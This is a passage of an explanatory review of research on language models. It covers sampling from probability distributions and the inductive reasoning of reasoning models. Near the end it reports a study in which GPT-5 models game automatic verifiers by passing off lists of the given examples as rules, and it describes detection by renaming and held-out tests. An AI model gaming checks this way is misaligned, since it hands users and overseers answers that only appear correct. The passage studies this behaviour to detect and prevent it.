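A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate program randomly draws one. The model therefore doesn't have to generate randomness itself. To simulate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, it only needs to give "heads" a probability of 0.7.

GPT-4o's probabilities are nowhere near this. In the 70/30 task, Jang and colleagues found that the logarithms of the two options' probabilities differed by 14.75, which means odds of about 2.5 million to one. Without the instruction to use a 70/30 split, the difference was only 6.5. Raising the temperature divides this difference, so to get odds of 7 to 3 we would need

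14.75 / T = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

or a temperature T of about 17. The maximum OpenAI allows is 2.

Much of the concentration seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to continue text into an assistant. Jang and colleagues measured the average error of OLMo 2, whose developers released a copy from each stage:

| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original training on text | 0.24 |
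| After imitating example answers | 0.32 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.44 |

Instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen also did worse than the originals. More training on text alone did not have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code and other text had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the original and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version. The proposed explanation is that if training rewards the single best answer, a model does best by always giving that answer.

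Post-training is not the only cause, because the original Llama, Mistral and Qwen models also failed on both target distributions that assigned uneven probabilities to five options. Gu, De and colleagues suggest that models favour numbers such as 7 and 42 because these are common in the training data. The order of the options also affected the models' choices, with "up" favoured in one ordering of five game controls and "left" and "right" in another.

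### Remedies that leave the drawing to a program

The most reliable remedy is to get the randomness from outside the model. Researchers have tested this by putting a random number in the prompt and by having a program draw from probabilities the model wrote, and both methods worked.

Letting the model write and run code is less foolproof. Gemini models correctly called Python's random-number function, but the software that ran the code apparently started from the same internal state each time, so separate calls gave the same result. Telling the models to initialize the generator with the current time solved this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction. Gu, De and colleagues propose a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls, but did not test one.

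### Remedies that use the model's own output

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) has the model write a random string and calculate its choice from that. For example, the characters k, 7 and Q have the standard codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. For a coin with a 70% chance of heads, the last digits 0 to 6 can mean heads, so the 3 in 243 gives heads. With a longer string, moderate biases in the individual characters tend to cancel out in the sum. In tests of five models on five kinds of choice, the method reduced the error in 24 of the 25 cases.

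However, the strings are far from random. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, found that Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of 95 available characters and that Qwen3.5-27B often began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". They have the model write two strings and compare them position by position, recording 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise. If both strings have the same biases, neither is more likely to have the higher character. Ties count as 0, so if the characters match 4% of the time, the probability of a 1 is 48% instead of 50%. These bits then make up the random number u. The two-string method had the lowest error in 24 of 25 tests on continuous distributions, although the single-string method was designed for choices among listed options.

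For simulated surveys, where each persona has to give an answer, Jang and colleagues varied the wording and the order of the options between calls. This reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36, but asking for the distribution directly gave an error of only 0.22.

### Training models to sample

Training can change the probabilities themselves. Fine-tuning by Baldelli and colleagues typically cut sampling error to between a quarter and a half of its previous level, but often made models worse at arithmetic.

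Jang and colleagues had suggested, without testing it, that training should reward groups of samples. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A single score for a whole group of answers teaches nothing under the usual method, which rewards each answer by how much it beats the group's average. Scoring several groups against one another did not lower the typical error on most of the training targets either. What worked was giving each answer its own reward:

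reward = 2 × (target probability − share of the other answers that agree)

Suppose 60 of 64 answers are heads for a coin that should land heads with probability 0.7. For each "heads" answer, 59 of the other 63 answers are also heads, so its reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.94), or about −0.47. For each "tails" answer, 3 of the other 63 are also tails, so its reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0.05), or about +0.50. Training therefore makes tails more likely.

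On types of distribution that were not in the training data, the new method reduced the error beyond what a perfect sampler would show from 0.59 to 0.38, and the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Training directly on the target probabilities reduced the error to 0.41 but lowered the test score from 58% to 48%. The new method still left large errors on rare outcomes. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it reduced the model's probability of heads from 68% to 4%, which is still eight times too high. Before this training, even a model this small could correctly state the type and parameters of at least 90% of the targets in five types of distribution, yet its samples were far off. Unlike GPT-4o, it could not accurately write out the probabilities of individual outcomes, and the ones it gave were as wrong as its samples.

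If the distribution is known and a program is available, this effort is unnecessary. Baldelli and colleagues note that an ordinary random-number generator is exact and takes less compute, and *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), which proposes a prompting method for coin flips, also accepts that an external sampler is better where one is available. Baldelli and colleagues think training is more useful for requests such as "tell me a random city", where nobody has listed the possible answers or their probabilities. Over 100 such requests with the same prompt, one of their methods raised the share of distinct answers from 11% to 49% for Qwen3-14B but lowered it from 36% to 19% for a small Llama model.

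## How longer reasoning and training affect induction

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models were worse at induction than non-reasoning models in four games with hidden rules. We might expect them to be better, because a long chain of thought gives a model room to propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another. Jin, Luo and colleagues published an extended version, *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

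### Games with hidden rules

Each game combined ordinary rules with special ones that the researchers had invented.

| Game | An ordinary rule | A special rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Move any number of squares diagonally | Move any number of squares in a straight line, then exactly two squares vertically |
| Poker | Three of a kind beats two pairs | Five consecutive primes (2, 3, 5, 7 and jack, which counts as 11) beat three of a kind |
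| Dice | A triple beats a pair | A roll with a prime total beats everything, even triples |
| Blackjack | A total of exactly 21 wins | A three-card straight flush counts as blackjack |

The models read a transcript of play and had to state the rules. Each chess transcript included eight types of piece, four with ordinary rules and four with special ones, and showed each piece at least three times. GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the true one. Three people reviewed 100 of its verdicts, and the majority agreed with GPT-4o on every one, but all 100 were about rules stated by o3.

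Most models scored above 90% on the ordinary rules. According to the paper's text, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65% on the special chess rule in the table, while reasoning models scored below 25%. The gap is less uniform in the paper's detailed results. The table's last column is an average calculated from those results.

| Model | Reasoning model | Chess rule in the table above | Average of six special chess rules |
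|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 56.7% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 48.0% | 30.6% |
| o1 | yes | 19.3% | 16.9% |
| o3 | yes | 21.3% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | yes | 34.0% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | yes | 38.0% | 16.8% |
| Grok-3 Mini | yes | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 13.3% | 8.6% |

The reasoning models still did clearly worse on average. Size may explain part of the gap, since Jin and colleagues list their main DeepSeek-R1 as a 32-billion-parameter version, far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step hardly changed its average (41.6%), so writing some reasoning before the answer did no harm by itself.

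Three moves may also be too few to identify a rule. Suppose a piece goes three columns right and two rows up, then five left and two down, then four right and two up. "Finish exactly two rows away" fits all three moves, but the true rule also allows the piece to go five squares straight up, which none of these moves shows. A judge who compares the stated rule with the intended one may reject an answer that fits everything in the transcript.

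### How errors enter a chain of thought

Jin and colleagues describe reasoning as the repeated correction of a guess. Let y be the right answer, treated as a point in space, and m the current guess. At each step, the model poses a sub-question and obtains the evidence

g = α(y − m) + ε

Here α, between −1 and 1, measures how well the sub-question is aimed, and ε is random error in answering it. The model then moves its guess by a fraction γ of g, so the remaining error e = y − m changes to

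e_new = (1 − γα) e_old − γε

The model can therefore fail by generating the wrong sub-question (α near zero or negative), answering it wrongly (large ε), or stopping at the wrong time and misstating its conclusion.

The paper also presents a theorem that the expected squared error first falls and then rises as the chain gets longer, so that every problem has an ideal length. This doesn't follow from the equations. If α and γ stay constant and σ² is the variance of ε, the expected squared error E in one dimension obeys

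E_new = (1 − γα)² E_old + γ²σ²

With α = 1, γ = 0.5, σ² = 1 and a starting value of 100, E falls to 25.25, then 6.56, then 1.89, and continues towards 1/3 without ever rising. Each step adds new noise but also shrinks the noise from earlier steps, which the proof doesn't account for. With α = −0.2, E grows by at least 21% at every step. The equations show how badly aimed reasoning can do harm, but they don't establish an ideal length.

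Jin and colleagues also had annotators classify the reasoning errors of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok-3 Mini. Wrong answers to sub-questions made up 79% to 95% of the errors, depending on the model and game. The most common type, at 40% to 61% of all errors, was "math overuse", or applying arithmetic where it didn't belong. The others were generalizing from too few cases and inventing rules without support.

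In one example, involving the special chess rule above, the model noted moves with coordinate differences of (2, 8) and (2, 11), calculated a straight-line distance of 7.28 for another move, and concluded that the piece could reach any square within a distance of about 8. But the distance for (2, 11) is √(2² + 11²) ≈ 11.2, so the model could have rejected this rule by checking it against a move it had already written down.

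Looking for arithmetic was reasonable for the special dice rules, however, because all four depend on numerical properties, such as whether the total is prime or whether odd and even numbers alternate.

### Three changes to the prompt

Jin and colleagues tried a separate remedy for each source of failure, then all three together. The first divides the work into fixed stages: list the elements, propose rules and check them. The second supplies a sample of careful reasoning that compares cases and avoids arithmetic. The third limits the output to 1,000 tokens. These are the average scores on the six special chess rules, again calculated from the published results:

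| Prompt | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3 Mini | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 17.1% | 13.7% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Fixed stages | 22.3% | 18.1% | 13.6% | 10.3% |
| Sample reasoning | 45.1% | 36.3% | 31.1% | 22.9% |
| Token limit | 30.1% | 16.6% | 18.2% | 14.0% |
| All three | 50.0% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 21.6% |

The token limit comes closest here to testing the effect of reasoning length. It helped all four models, o3 the most, but the sample reasoning helped each of them more. The sample mentions swaps, diagonal moves and symmetry, all of which appear in the special chess rules, so it may have helped partly by narrowing the hypothesis class. The published results for these prompts cover only reasoning models, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o would have gained as much.

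Jin and colleagues suggest that the remedies also help with mathematics, because o3's score on a set of competition problems rose from 45% to 65%. The set had only 20 problems, so o3 solved four more than before.

### Why other studies favour reasoning models

Reasoning models led in FalsifyBench, and GPT-5 was far ahead of the other models in MatheMagic when it had eight examples. The best of 18 models on *CodeARC*, a benchmark of 1,114 hidden functions, was also a reasoning model, o3-mini, which inferred 52.7% of the functions.

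Model age does not seem to explain the difference in results, because o3-mini dates from the same period as o1 and o3, which did badly in the games. In Jin and colleagues' results, o3 was no better than o1 on the special chess rules, and the later version of DeepSeek-R1 gained only three points.

The type of rule probably matters too. The special rules conflict with what models know about chess and poker, and no reasoning model had much trouble with the ordinary ones. But MatheMagic's rules also conflict with ordinary arithmetic, and GPT-5 did fairly well on those, so this conflict can't be the whole explanation.

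A misleading first guess can keep causing errors if nothing challenges it. In one poker game, o3 decided that the hand with more distinct ranks wins. This fits a case in which five different primes beat three of a kind, but a single pair beating five unrelated cards would refute it. In CodeARC, the model can look for such counterexamples by querying the hidden function with inputs of its choice, and a tester also looks for differences between the model's candidate and the hidden function. In the games, the model has to check its guesses itself, using only the transcript.

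The lack of checking seems the most plausible of these explanations, given the chess example, but none of the studies isolates it. Comparing different models also can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Jhaveri and colleagues came closer by switching reasoning on and off in the same three Qwen3 models, all of which did better at the number task with it on. Running the four games with reasoning on and off, and with and without a program that checks each rule against the transcript, would separate the effects of reasoning and checking.

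### Reinforcement learning on four kinds of reasoning

Reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, mostly on deductive tasks such as mathematics and code. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, studied how such training affects other kinds of reasoning. They trained small models from scratch, so that they knew everything the models had seen. The training texts were artificial stories about people, their relatives and their possessions, with four types of question:

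- Deduction: Alice gives a ball to Bob, who lends it to Carol. Who has it now?
- Abduction: the story omits an event or a starting fact. What was it?
- Induction: several pairs of people are connected in the same way, each through a father's brother. What is the relation called?
- Analogy: one pair of people shows a relation. Who has the same relation to a third person?

Zhu and colleagues varied two kinds of difficulty separately. Depth is the number of events that affect the object in question, and it ranges from 1 to 10. Environment complexity is how much else happens, and it ranges from 1 to 6. Level 1 has one object and at most eight people, while level 6 has five interwoven histories and up to 25 people.

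The main models had 107 million parameters. They were first trained on 3.2 million stories of low depth and complexity, then on 220,000 tasks with reinforcement learning. The reward was 0 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a right one, plus another 0.8 if the derivation was also right. Across 15 versions of this second stage, training on a mixture of depths and complexities worked better than extending only one of them. Mixing all difficulties from the start also worked better than moving from easy to hard tasks with the same amount of training.

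At difficulty levels not used in the reinforcement learning, deduction, induction and analogy improved about 50% to 70% as much as they did at the levels used, but abduction got worse. Zhu and colleagues attribute this decline to the need to reason backwards through several steps while other events in the story offer false leads.

Gains in deduction tended to come with gains in abduction, and gains in induction with gains in analogy. These correlations are weak evidence of transfer between kinds of reasoning, because all 15 versions were trained on all four kinds in the same proportions. Measuring transfer directly would require training on one kind and testing on another.

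The induction results are also weak evidence of whether the model can invent rules. There were only 23 possible relations, each with a standard name, so the model had to recognize a known pattern. Depth counts events that happen to objects, and these events don't affect family relationships, so good results at new depths are unsurprising.

Zhu and colleagues gave the same test to existing models, with three worked examples in each prompt:

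| Model | Deduction | Abduction | Induction | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1% | 26.2% | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 26.5% | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.5% | 26.4% | 79.7% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.5% | 13.5% | 61.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.0% | 8.5% | 60.3% | 49.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 25.6% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 59.4% | 7.8% | 27.0% | 34.7% |
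| Best 107M model from the study | 56.3% | 17.7% | 82.2% | 86.5% |

The small model's high scores reflect its specialized training. Abduction was by far the hardest task for the strongest models, and a larger version of the small model with about a billion parameters scored only 33.5% on it.

In the induction column, two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored below Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model of the same size, while the leading models of 2026 scored above it. These scores fit the idea that early reasoning models had a weakness that later ones overcame, though Qwen3.6-27B, also a 2026 model, scored only 26.9%. Some low scores may reflect trouble with the format, because the test required the derivation as well as the answer to match.

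### Why induction is harder to reward

A program can usually grade deduction by comparing the model's final answer with the right one. Zhu and colleagues could grade induction the same way because each relation had a single name. But most rules can be written in several correct ways, such as (−1)ⁿ and cos(nπ) in the earlier example, so a program that compares strings would reject some right answers. Chen and colleagues add that reward models, which are trained to score answers, also struggle when several answers are valid.

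The alternative is to run the rule and check what it predicts. But if the check uses only the examples in the prompt, a model can pass by listing them. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found reasoning models doing this on puzzles about trains. The prompt gives each train's direction and details of its cars, and the model must write a logical rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". GPT-5-mini sometimes wrote that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east and so on. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a rule that a train goes east if it contains one of several individually named cars.

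The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, all trained with rewards from automatic checks, produced such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. The lists were much more common on hard puzzles, with 458 in the ten hardest levels and 40 in the ten easiest. GPT-5-mini wrote none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Longer reasoning can therefore occur alongside less induction, even in models with higher overall scores.

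Helff and colleagues detect the lists by renaming every train and car and running the model's answer again. A rule like "has a red car" still works, but a list entry like "train 0 goes east" doesn't. They also trained two copies of the same model, basing one's reward on the original names and the other's on the new names. The first copy learned to write lists partway through training and did so increasingly often, while the second hardly wrote any. This shows that the reward can cause the behaviour, at least on these puzzles.

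Renaming doesn't catch every bad rule. A long patchwork such as "has a red car, or a short blue car and three wheels" refers only to properties, so it passes the renaming test even if it fits only the given trains. Testing the rule on held-out cases, which the model has not seen, can catch both lists and patchworks. A list contains no entry for a new train, and a patchwork will probably get some new trains wrong. The test needs enough new cases, though, because a rule that is wrong 10% of the time still has about a 12% chance of passing 20 random ones.

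Held-out cases can also penalize a reasonable answer. If a train with a red car goes east and one with a blue car goes west, "has a red car" and "has no blue car" both fit as rules for going east. The direction of a new train with only a green car will contradict one of these rules, even though the prompt gave no reason to prefer the other. The reward is fair only if just one rule fits the examples, or if the prompt makes clear which kinds of rule to prefer.

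Because the automatic check will make mistakes, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes auditing some responses for correctness and using the results to adjust the training.

### Training on synthetic rules

Training problems for induction are easy to produce by starting from the rule. Given the rule "swap the first and last numbers", a model or program can turn [7, 2, 8, 6] into [6, 2, 8, 7], and a few such pairs make a problem whose answer is already known. ItD, a 2024 method, has a language model generate training data by deduction this way. Chen and colleagues report that it significantly improved the model's ability to learn rules from a few examples. However, the model may misapply a rule and produce false examples, as GPT-4 often did with its own rules in Qiu and colleagues' experiments.

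If the rule is a program, a computer can apply it without such mistakes. *Code-Driven Inductive Synthesis* (2025) introduced CodeSeq, a training set based on number sequences. The model has to write code that calculates any term of a sequence from its position, and automatic tests check the results. For 2, 6, 12, 20, 30, the tests could include the sixth term, 42. Code for n(n + 1) would pass, but a program that stored only the first five terms would fail. *Code-driven Number Sequence Calculation* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) developed the approach further.

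Models trained on CodeSeq improved on tests of coding and general reasoning. Some of that improvement could come from practice in writing code, so the results don't show that the models became better at finding unfamiliar rules. The fine-tuning experiment in MatheMagic tested this more directly, with mixed results on the rules left out of training. But it trained a small model to imitate correct answers, and reinforcement learning with held-out cases might transfer better. Zhu and colleagues' results don't show whether training helps with unfamiliar rules, because the same 23 relations appeared in training and in the test.
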